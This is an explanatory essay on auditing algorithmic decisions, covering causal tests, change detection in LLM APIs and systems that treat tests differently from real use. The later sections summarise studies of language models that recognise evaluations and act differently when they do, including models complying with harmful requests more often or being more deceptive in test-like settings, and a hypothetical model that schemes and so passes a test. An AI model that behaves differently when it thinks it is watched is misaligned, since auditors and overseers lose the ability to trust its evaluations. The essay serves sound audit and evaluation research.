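An auditor working from a log has to assume something about the data. Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z, then testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. This keeps false alarms under control if both predictions are accurate enough, though it can miss a dependence that doesn't show up as a correlation. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) traces the difficulties of kernel tests, a popular and more flexible family, to errors in estimating how the variables depend on Z. A "significant"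 result may therefore reflect a poor prediction model and not discrimination. Such choices matter in practice, as the bird results were unstable when the test threshold changed.

### Condor: auditing rankings without queries

Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, designed a method called Condor for auditors who have a ranking of people and data about them but can't query the system. Condor asks whether the ranking still depends on a sensitive attribute once the task-relevant features are fixed:

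1. It measures how similar each pair of people is in their features, their sensitive attributes and their rank.
2. It removes from the other two sets of similarities whatever the features can predict.
3. It measures the association that remains on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It fits a model that predicts the sensitive attributes from the features, uses it to generate 1,000 artificial versions of those attributes, and repeats the measurement on each. The p-value is the share of artificial versions that score at least as high as the real data.

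A separate test checks whether the sensitive attribute and the ranking are related when nothing is held fixed. The two tests have four possible combinations of results:

| Related overall? | Related once features are fixed? | Condor's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The attribute has no influence |
| Yes | No | Indirect influence: attribute → features → ranking |
| Yes | Yes | Direct influence: attribute → ranking |
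| No | Yes | Causally impossible |

These interpretations assume faithfulness, that the features affect the ranking but the ranking doesn't affect the features, and that nothing causes the sensitive attribute. A ranking tuned like the bank's adjusted approvals would violate faithfulness. It would be unrelated to gender overall but related to it once the features were fixed, the "impossible" combination. An auditor who gets this result should suspect that effects are cancelling out.

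Hidden causes can produce false findings in Condor as well. Suppose a ranking doesn't use gender but does use a credit file that isn't in the auditor's data. Unemployment lowers both income and the quality of the file, and women earn less than men with the same work history. A woman has therefore, on average, been unemployed less than a man with the same income, so she has a better file and a higher rank. Condor would report a direct influence of gender. Ferrara and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the ranking uses no undisclosed data. The finding of indirect influence has a similar weakness, because the case where an employer determines both gender and postcode would also produce it.

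In simulations with 1,000 people, Condor detected direct influence when there was some and generally not when there was none. When the researchers replaced the sensitive attribute in real data with random noise, Condor correctly found no influence, while two of the three rival tests reported one. But it can miss real influence. In one experiment, the researchers ranked people in the COMPAS data by a weighted mix of two scores, one based on the features and one on the sensitive attributes. Condor reported no influence while the weight on the sensitive attributes was below about one half. The researchers describe this as correct, but any weight above zero is an influence by their own construction. (The second score may vary less than the first, so a weight of 0.4 need not mean that 40% of the ranking depends on it.)

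Condor was also applied to five real datasets, with the outcome in each used as the ranking. Most sensitive attributes showed no influence, but race showed a direct influence in the Adult census data. The outcome in that dataset is whether someone earns over $50,000, which no algorithm decided. The result shows that race is related to income beyond what the recorded features explain, and wealth or unequal schooling could account for that.

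### The Berkeley data with a hidden cause

The original study of Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees, because the gap between men's and women's admission rates disappeared within departments. The statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor, such as state of residence, could affect both an applicant's choice of department and their chance of admission.

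To see how this could conceal discrimination, suppose one department admits people at these rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| From within the state | 60% | 50% |
| From elsewhere | 20% | 10% |

In both rows, the admission rate for women is ten percentage points lower than for men. But if half of the male applicants and three quarters of the female applicants are from within the state, the department admits 40% of each group.

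Bhadane and colleagues tested the data while allowing for such a factor. They assume that no hidden cause affects applicants' sex and that the data are not a biased selection. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for every department d,

P(applies to d and gets in, given one sex) + P(applies to d and is rejected, given the other sex) ≤ 1

If sex has no direct effect on admission, whether department d would admit a person doesn't depend on that person's sex. The first probability covers only people whom d would admit, and the second only people whom it would reject. Nobody belongs to both groups, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A sum above 1 would show that sex directly affects admission.

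They applied this to the six largest departments. The inequality held in all of a million random draws of the true probabilities, weighted by how well they fit the data. But this doesn't rule out discrimination by the university, because a model with discrimination can also satisfy the inequality. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data.

The test is also very unlikely to find discrimination here. If 30% of men and 30% of women applied to one department, and it admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would be only 0.6. It can't exceed 1 unless more than half of the men or more than half of the women apply to the same department. If the department instead admitted half of each sex, the direct effect of being a woman could be anything from −70 to +70 percentage points, according to bounds that Bhadane and colleagues cite.

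### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Those bounds are so wide because they allow for a hidden cause of any strength. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong one would have to be to overturn a finding. Suppose an auditor has the bank's log without postcodes and sees that it approved 90% of men and 70% of women. If gender has no direct effect, and a hidden yes-or-no factor raises everyone's chance of approval by the same amount, then

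gap = (share of men with the factor − share of women with it) × effect of the factor on approval

To explain all 20 points, the factor would need one of these combinations:

| Effect on approval | How much more common among men |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 20 points |
| 50 points | 40 points |
| 25 points | 80 points |
| Under 20 points | No difference is large enough |

The auditor then has to judge whether such a factor could exist. In this case one does, since living in postcode A raises approval by 50 points and is 40 points more common among men. If no recorded feature came close to that combination, a finding of direct discrimination would be more credible. Such a factor could much more easily account for a gap of two points, since one with a ten-point effect would need to be only 20 points more common among men.

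The same formula shows how much discrimination a hidden factor could conceal. In the hypothetical Berkeley department, in-state residency raises the chance of admission by 40 percentage points and is 25 percentage points more common among women. Multiplying the two gives an advantage of 10 percentage points, which exactly offsets the disadvantage women face.

Sensitivity analysis doesn't show whether the hidden cause exists, so someone still has to decide how firmly to state the result. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) argue that the strength of a fairness claim, and the action an institution takes on it, should match the evidence. They want auditors to disclose their assumptions, leave room for other defensible models, and accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding.

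Zanna and colleagues ran three discovery algorithms on the Adult census data and looked for directed paths to salary. PC found a direct link from sex and several indirect ones. GES, which searches for the graph that best fits the data, kept the direct link from sex but found no path from race. FCI found only one fully directed path, from marital status. Part of the disagreement is expected because PC and GES assume no hidden confounders, while FCI allows for them. Variables that nearly determine one another may also have contributed, since one column reveals the sex of anyone listed as a husband or wife. Zanna and colleagues stress that "no pathway identified" is a much weaker statement than "race has no effect".

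They propose that every causal fairness claim come with a Causal Card, which records the model, its assumptions and omissions, and whether the claim is stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. A claim of direct discrimination based on the bank's log without postcodes would be assumption-sensitive, and the card would list the missing postcodes as the reason. The card wouldn't make the claim more accurate, but a regulator who read it would know to ask for the postcodes before fining the bank.

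## Whether the system stays the same during and after the audit

An auditor who has ruled out hidden causes still knows only how the system answered during the audit. Any conclusion about later decisions assumes that the mechanism, the rule that maps inputs to outputs, stays the same. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, build this assumption into structural causal models, in which each equation represents a mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes on it.

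The audit also has to assume that the system stays the same between queries. Two forms that differ only in the gender field reach the bank at different moments. If the decisions differ, the gender field may have caused the difference, or the bank may have changed something in between.

### What can change

An operator may replace its model, retrain it on recent cases, move the pass mark, or rewrite a language model's system prompt (its standing instructions). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

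Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Nobody detected them for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

A personalised system can give two people different answers to the same form even if its rule hasn't changed, because each person's history is also an input, one the auditor hasn't set. Fresh accounts solve this, but they only show how the system treats new users.

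In a live trial, the operator gives some users a new version and compares the results. If a bank put 10% of accounts on the new version, an auditor with one account would miss it nine times out of ten. The auditor would need 29 accounts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### An update in the middle of an audit

Suppose a system ignores which group applicants belong to. It approves 60% of applications in one week and, after an update, 70% in the next. An auditor sends 1,000 applications from group A in the first week and 1,000 similar ones from group B in the second, and finds a 10-point difference. Group membership has no effect, but the graph contains another path:

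group ← week → version → decision

The week determined both which group the auditor asked about and which version of the system processed the applications. If the auditor's table omits both the week and the version, the week is a hidden common cause. A larger sample doesn't correct the error. With 1,000 applications per group, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 100,000 audits, so the false finding looks very convincing.

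Mixing the order removes it:

| Plan | Group A approved | Group B approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A in week 1, all of B in week 2 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 80% of A and 20% of B in week 1, the rest in week 2 | 62% | 68% | 6 points |
| Half of each group in each week | 65% | 65% | None |

The auditor can shuffle all 2,000 applications, or pair each application from A with one from B and send the two together in random order. Pairing keeps the groups balanced even if the update arrives midweek and the auditor doesn't know about it. AdFisher's blocks of ten browsers served the same purpose. An auditor who recorded the dates could still rescue the audit under the second plan by comparing the groups within each week, but not under the first plan, where no week contains both groups.

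A mixed audit can still give a wrong result if the system changes partway through. If the old version treated the groups alike and the new one favoured B by 20 points, the audit would report a gap of about 10 points, which is wrong for both versions. The auditor should therefore check whether the gap changed over time.

A halving search is also vulnerable to updates, because each step compares a new answer with earlier ones. If the system is updated during the search, the search could end at a field that has no effect. Resending the last two forms takes two queries and usually exposes the mistake.

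### Detecting a change

The simplest check is to send the system the same reference forms at the start of the audit, at intervals during it, and afterwards. If the system normally makes the same decision each time it receives a given form, one different decision shows that something has changed. Forms close to the decision threshold are the most useful. If a lender requires a credit score above 700, forms with scores of 700 and 701 would reveal any change in the threshold, whereas a random set of forms might miss a small one.

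Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor needs a statistical test to detect a change. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared a set of answers from the interface under test with a set from a reference, which can be a published model or the same interface at an earlier date. Their best test lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which the text matches. If answers from different sets match at fewer positions than answers from the same set, the two sources probably differ.

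Later tests are cheaper or detect smaller changes. The 2025 method by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sends the single letter "x", asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and compares the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Only 23% of the interfaces they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

The 2026 method needs only the text. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the model's randomness set to the minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input sometimes produces one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens no longer appears.

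Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a test to detect whether a reseller has secretly substituted a cheaper model. The auditor prompts the model to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. For each of five prompts, the auditor tests whether the answer frequencies differ from those of a trusted source. The auditor then combines the five p-values.

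The table uses two measures of accuracy. Power is the share of real changes that a test detects. AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Changes in the experiments | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Compressed or watermarked models | Median power 77.4%, with about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts | Under $1 per test |
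| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Small edits, such as brief extra training | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | Small edits | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Miao and colleagues | A completely different model | Over 99.5% correct for four models, with 250 answers | $0.003 to $0.048 per test |

The last accuracy figure is a poor measure of false alarms. It averages 15 substitutions with one honest case, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would lower it by only about 0.3 percentage points. An auditor who ran such a test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

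Changes are common. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 gave different answers from the published models. The 2025 study checked 189 interfaces hourly and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per interface per year. The 2026 study found eight lasting changes on 53 interfaces in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

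An alarm doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters for the audit. Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings can trigger an alarm even when the model stays the same. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two sources' answers to coding problems was only moderately related to the difference in how many they got right (R² = 0.39). An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the audit. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the operator treats the reference queries like any others.

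If a live trial assigns each request separately, the answers come from a mixture of versions. When a share π of requests goes to the new version, the frequency of any answer is

(1 − π) × frequency under the old version + π × frequency under the new one

If the old version approves 60%, the new one approves 70% and the auditor observes 63%, then π, the share of queries the new version answers, is 0.3. But a single version that approves 63% would produce the same rate, so the auditor needs several prompts and a record of how each version answers them. Miao and colleagues estimate π this way for resellers that mix two models. They tested the estimates only in simulations, where precision improved with more queries.

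### Adding time to the causal graph

If time or setting might matter, the auditor can include it as a variable. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) proposes pooling the data from all settings into one table, adding columns that describe the setting, and running an ordinary discovery algorithm such as FCI on the result.

Suppose the bank's approval rate rises from one month to the next. The auditor adds the month to the log and tests whether the month still helps to predict the decision once income and postcode are fixed. If it doesn't, the applicants changed but the rule probably didn't. If it does, the auditor adds an arrow from month to decision in the graph, which means either the bank changed its rule or something missing from the log changed.

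The algorithm also needs background knowledge. Auditors can usually assume that the system doesn't affect the setting, since no loan decision can change the month. Assuming that the setting and the system have no hidden common cause is riskier. Mooij and colleagues imagine an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide which plants get sugar dissolved in water and which get nothing. If the table records only the sugar, an analyst will conclude that sugar makes plants grow. The coin toss was fair, but it also determined which plants got water. Similarly, if a bank moves its pass mark on the day it switches to a new supplier of credit data, an auditor can't use a date column to separate the effects of the two changes.

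Changes of setting can also help identify causes. In another of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive or whether some pupils are inclined to both. Suppose a government bans the games, pupils play less, and aggression falls. Assuming faithfulness, if aggression is the same before and after the ban among pupils who play the same number of hours, then playing is a cause of aggression and the correlation doesn't come from a hidden confounder.

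Invariant causal prediction, which *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* treats as a prime example of discovery from several settings, relies on the same principle. If a set of inputs contains all the direct causes of the decision, the decision should depend on those inputs in the same way in every setting. In the log that omitted postcodes, the bank approved everyone at the north branch. If the bank closed the south branch and everyone went north, the north branch's approval rate would fall to 80%. The approval rate for each combination of income and postcode would stay the same, so the branch can't be the explanation. This reasoning fails if the bank also changes its rule.

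### What carries over to another setting

An auditor may want to apply a result from one city or year to another without repeating the whole audit. Pearl and Bareinboim call this transportability and represent it with a selection diagram, which is a causal graph with an extra arrow from a selection variable S into every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. Where there is no such arrow, the auditor assumes the mechanism is the same.

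In the loan example, changing the postcode field from "elsewhere" to "A" raises the approval rate by 50 points, because it helps everyone with a low income and nobody with a high one. In a second city, the effect depends on what differs:

| Difference in the second city | S points to | Effect of the postcode field |
|---|---|---|
| More applicants live in A | Postcode | Still 50 points |
| 80% of applicants have a low income | Income | 80 points |
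| The bank uses a different rule | Decision | Unknown until someone measures it there |

The second row uses what Pearl and Bareinboim call a transport formula. The auditor takes the effect at each income level from the first city and weights it by the income levels in the second city, which gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 points. With the same rule and the same housing pattern, the gap between men and women would also change, from 20 points to 32, so a bank could fail an audit in one city and pass in another without treating any individual differently.

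The right formula depends on why the settings differ, which the auditor may not be able to tell from the data. Suppose the auditor doesn't know people's incomes, and knows only the effect of the postcode among owners of cheap phones and among owners of expensive ones. Cheap phones are more common in the second city. If that is because people there are poorer, the postcode has a larger effect than in the first city, but if it is because shops there discount cheap phones, the effect is the same. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point using language skills as a proxy for age.

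### How long a result lasts

An audit result holds until the rule or the applicants change enough to affect it. For language models, the rate of 0.86 suspected changes a year gives a rough idea of how long that might be. If changes came at random at that rate, 81% of interfaces would be unchanged after three months and 42% after a year. New York City accepts bias audits up to a year old, by which time more than half of such interfaces would have changed. But the 2025 study found large differences between providers, from 2.2 changes per interface per year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI.

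*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers operators that may change the model but must preserve the property under audit, such as the gap in approval rates. It studies which updates preserve that property and how many labelled cases the auditor then needs. A bank could keep its gap at 20 points while shifting the cause from postcode to gender, so a causal finding may become outdated sooner than a finding about the gap.

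The operator could settle most of these questions by logging, for every decision,

- the time and the version of the model,
- the pass mark and any system prompt,
- the inputs the system used, including data it looked up,
- the user's group in any live trial.

The auditor could then state which version a finding applies to and what share of the year's decisions that version made. If the operator also kept old versions in working order, the auditor could send both versions the same forms and see which decisions an update had changed.

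Reference queries can partly check the log. If the answers change on a day with no recorded update, the log may be incomplete. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer would be stronger evidence. But according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, one such method takes several minutes per proof for a medium-sized language model, and even the faster alternative requires the provider's cooperation. That cooperation may be hard to get without a legal duty. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

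## What happens when the system answers tests differently

A system that has not been updated for a year can still answer auditors differently from customers if it has one rule for queries that look like tests and another for everything else. Sending the same reference forms every week will not reveal the difference if neither rule changes.

Let T be 1 if the system, or the operator's software around it, treats a query as a test, and 0 if not. The auditor usually can't see T. It may depend on the inputs under study, such as the postcode, and on cues the auditor doesn't record, such as the wording of a letter. Those cues depend on the source of the query, meaning whether an auditor or a customer sent it. The causal graph then has these paths:

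- inputs → decision
- inputs → T → decision
- source → inputs
- source → T

All three assumptions behind an audit can now fail. An intervention should affect the output only through the variable the auditor changed, but editing an input can also change T and so affect the decision by a second route.

The mechanism is no longer stable either. The equation for the decision may be the same everywhere once T is one of its inputs, but T is missing from the auditor's table. If T is 1 more often in the audit than in ordinary use, the rule from recorded inputs to decisions differs between the two. (A selection diagram would show this as an extra arrow into T.)

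If a log mixes test queries with customers' applications, the source of each entry is a hidden confounder, because it influences both the inputs and T. Auditors can avoid this problem by analysing only their own randomised queries, which all have the same source.

### The size of the error

Take queries with recorded inputs x. Let f₁(x) be the approval rate when the system treats such a query as a test, and f₀(x) the rate when it doesn't. Let r_audit(x) and r_use(x) be the shares of such queries that it treats as tests in the audit and in ordinary use. If the source makes no difference except through x and T, then

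audited rate = r_audit(x) × f₁(x) + (1 − r_audit(x)) × f₀(x)

rate in use = r_use(x) × f₁(x) + (1 − r_use(x)) × f₀(x)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

error = (f₁(x) − f₀(x)) × (r_audit(x) − r_use(x))

The error is the change in behaviour multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the system classifies tests and customers as tests, so it is zero if either factor is zero. For example, a system that classifies a tenth of tests and a tenth of customers as tests produces no error.

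Approval rates lie between 0% and 100%, so the error can't be larger than the difference in recognition rates. If recognition is five percentage points more common in the audit, the audited approval rate is wrong by at most five points. The effect of an input is a difference between two approval rates, so it could be wrong by up to ten points.

In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) study the same gap between behaviour in test-like and ordinary contexts, without assuming that recognition causes it. They prove that a score averaged over both kinds of context can't reveal the gap. If half the contexts are test-like, a system that always passes in those and never in the others scores 50%, and so does a system that passes half the time in both.

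### A bank that ignores postcodes in tests

Suppose that when the bank's system detects a test, it ignores the postcode and approves only people with a high income. It detects 80% of the auditor's queries, regardless of their contents, and never classifies a customer's application as a test.

| | Ordinary use | Recognised tests | Whole audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, postcode A | 100% | 50% | 60% |
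| Approval rate, elsewhere | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Effect of the postcode field | 50 points | None | 10 points |
| Approval rate, men | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Approval rate, women | 70% | 50% | 54% |
| Gap between men and women | 20 points | None | 4 points |

For postcode A, the error is (50 − 100) × (0.8 − 0) = −40 points. For other postcodes it is zero, so the measured effect of the postcode is 40 points too low. A regulator with a tolerance of ten points would pass this bank, although its real gap is twice the limit.

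Paired queries have a different problem if recognition varies from one submission to the next. Two identical forms from a low earner in A would get different decisions 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and so would two forms that differed only in gender. A single changed decision therefore no longer proves that a field matters. The auditor also has to send identical pairs, and check whether the edited pairs get different decisions more often than the identical ones.

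An irrelevant field can also seem to matter. Suppose the form asks for a first name, and the system now treats a query as a test only if the gender field doesn't match the name. The auditor edits the gender field and leaves the name alone:

| Auditor's edit | Men's forms approved | Women's forms approved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| "Woman" on every form | 50% | 70% | 60% |
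| "Man" on every form | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Writing "woman" instead of "man" seems to lower applicants' approval rate by ten points, though neither of the bank's rules uses gender. The table suggests that this reading is mistaken, because relabelling applicants in either direction lowers their approval rate. A bias against women would normally make relabelling women as men raise it. If the auditor changed the name to match the gender field, the effect would disappear.

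### What FCI makes of it

With the postcode in the log, and the assumption that postcodes don't cause gender, FCI returned

gender ◦→ postcode → decision ←◦ income

Now suppose that half the entries in the log are unmarked test forms. The auditor filled in every field by tossing a coin, and the system identified them all as tests. Test forms then make up 38% of men's entries from postcode A and 56% of women's, because fewer female customers live there. The bank approves every customer from A but only half of the test forms, so the log shows approval rates in A of 81% for men and 72% for women.

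Gender therefore still helps to predict the decision once the postcode is fixed. FCI keeps a link between them and returns two paths from gender:

gender ◦→ postcode ◦→ decision ←◦ income

gender ◦→ decision

FCI's links allow for hidden causes, so this graph isn't strictly wrong, but an auditor could easily mistake the new link for direct discrimination. FCI can also no longer establish that the postcode is a cause, because gender and the decision are no longer independent once the postcode is fixed. Adding a column for the source of each form would solve both problems, because gender and the decision are independent once the postcode and the source are fixed.

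An auditor who analyses only the test forms may fail to find a link that exists. If the system recognises 80% of the test forms and the auditor submits 50 for each postcode, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the ten-point effect about five times in six, and FCI would then delete the link between postcode and decision. If the system recognises every test form, the effect would be absent from the data however many queries the auditor sent.

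### Findings that survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by how well they hold up when a system behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Claims that a system can do something hold up best. Suppose the auditor randomises the postcode, the postcode doesn't affect whether the system recognises a test, and approval rates differ by postcode. Then the postcode matters under at least one of the bank's two rules, the one for tests or the one for customers. But the auditor can't rely on the size of the difference, and finding no difference shows little about how the system treats customers.

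Claims that a rate stays below a limit are the most fragile. In one of Vishwarupe and colleagues' examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests and passes because the limit is 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in ordinary use, the true rate is 25% and the model should have failed.

Knowing the direction of the change helps. If recognizing a test can only make the bank's gap smaller, the audited gap is a lower bound on the real one. An audit that found a 15-point gap would still be enough to fail the bank at a tolerance of ten points.

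### Why a scoring formula can't recognise a test

The bank's original one-line rule receives only an income and a postcode, so it cannot treat an auditor's form differently from a customer's form with the same values. For any given form, recognition is therefore equally common in the audit and in ordinary use, so the error is zero. The same is true of a logistic regression or a decision tree that handles each form separately. Such a model may respond strangely to an unusual form, but it would respond the same way if a customer sent it.

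The operator can use information that isn't an input to the formula, such as which account submitted a form, to choose which rule or model processes that form. A simple model therefore doesn't protect an audit against an operator that tailors its answers, so the auditor may need a second source of answers or checked queries.

A language model can itself distinguish tests from real queries because it processes the whole prompt, including details the auditor doesn't count as inputs. Two CVs may list the same degree and job titles, but one may name an employer that sounds invented. If the auditor sent exactly the text a customer had sent, with the same instructions and history, the model would have no way to distinguish the two queries.

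### How often language models recognise tests

To measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, researchers ask it, read what it writes unprompted, or examine its internal activity. The three methods give very different results.

Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test measures how well it can tell when it tries. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models this way on a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

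However, the models also misclassified a lot of real use as testing. When six of them classified real coding sessions, about half of their answers were "evaluation". The question may have made that answer more likely, so these answers are a poor estimate of how often a model would take a session for a test without being asked.

Open models seem to be worse at recognizing tests, and part of their success comes from formatting. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, against 0.819 for people. On prompts where a benchmark-like format no longer gave away the purpose, the best score was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

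Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether models recognise tests, both when asked and unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they took records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, had a language model summarise the tasks, and reran them in a simulated environment with realistic tools. Given one real and one simulated session, the best of three Claude models picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

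The researchers also wrote scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research, and the models distinguished these from real use much more easily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

Souly and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. They reduced the first kind, but a request to weaken another model's safeguards may reasonably make a model suspicious. Loan and hiring audits have an advantage because assessing applications is the system's normal task. If that task does arouse suspicion, it should do so equally often with real applicants, and the error depends only on the difference between the test and real rates.

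Few studies measure that difference directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with real traffic by how often a language model called Beam mentions being tested. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a much larger difference from Anthropic's work on internal activity. Signs that the model thought it was being tested appeared in about 26% of problems from a software benchmark and 16% of cases in a destructive coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. If those readings are accurate, recognizing the test could have changed the average result on the software benchmark by at most about 26 points.

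Models probably recognize tests more often than they say so unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish tests from real prompts using the internal activity of each of the six models they studied. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show it. However, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that the usual detectors of internal signals respond mostly to the format of benchmarks, so a high reading may mean only that a prompt looks like a benchmark question.

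Leading models are recognising tests more often. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI found more such signs in that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

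### How often recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test often behaves no differently. Souly and colleagues describe models that raise the possibility of a test, do the task anyway, and later reason as if the situation were real. Anthropic writes that awareness of being tested has so far had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5.

Nayan and colleagues measured how compliance changed across 35 open models when they added different framings to 200 harmful requests. Only 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing had a significant effect. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader, and 12.2% of those that described the situation as real. The last two figures are the best estimates of f₁ and f₀ here, and they differ by only one percentage point. Comparing the grader framing with the plain request would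 have suggested an effect nearly five times as large, but most of that difference seems to come from adding any such remark.

However, averages can hide large changes in individual models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. The type of test may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of ability than as a test of safety. If so, a single yes-or-no variable T is too crude, and f₁ needs a separate value for each kind of test.

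When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of test recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025). The model was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors, so test recognition explained only part of its improvement.

Such experiments may overestimate the effect of recognition because the intervention can also change something else. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found neurons that behave differently when a model writes that it is being tested, and held 5,000 of them at their usual levels. The model QwQ-32B then almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. But the missing remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half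 came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. The intervention had affected the output through a second route, which broke the same condition that a rewritten CV can break.

The direction of the change also varies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved better when it recognised a test. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, and the models became less deceptive and refused more often, which suggests that they had behaved worse when the prompts looked like tests. An auditor who doesn't know the direction therefore can't assume that a test shows a system at its best, or treat the gap measured in an audit as a lower bound on the gap in real use.

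Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals, deception and sabotage. It shows that both factors in the error can be above zero, but it doesn't give their values for a model that sorts CVs or loan applications, so the auditor has to estimate them for each system.

### Realistic queries

The most obvious remedy is to make test queries look like ordinary ones. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists this remedy and two that an auditor with only query access can't use: keeping information about evaluations out of the training data, and suppressing awareness inside the model. Suppression also has the side effects that Feng and colleagues found.

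Telling the model that it is in real use doesn't work well. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability that they were being evaluated at between 15% and 55%. Removing clues seems to work better. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) scanned its prompts for words that could give away which tools were reliable. Explicit mentions of a test then appeared in none of 35,095 pieces of reasoning from one model and 37 of 44,240 from another, but the study had no comparison version with the clues left in.

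For a loan audit, the best starting point is a real application with one change. But making that change look natural can require changing something else. An auditor who edits the gender field has to change the first name too, or the mismatch may make the application look like a test. The new name may then suggest a different class or age, so the audit also needs control swaps between names of the same gender.

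The auditor can check realism by mixing test queries with real ones and asking people, or another model, to sort them. If the sorters can tell them apart, the test queries need more work. Even if they can't, the system may detect a difference they missed. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Realistic queries reduce the error, but they can't show that it is zero.

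### Comparison with recorded decisions

An auditor who has a log can measure the error directly for past customer applications by resubmitting them and comparing the new decisions with the recorded ones. If the log is accurate and the model hasn't changed, any systematic difference is the audited rate minus the rate in use, which is the left-hand side of the error formula.

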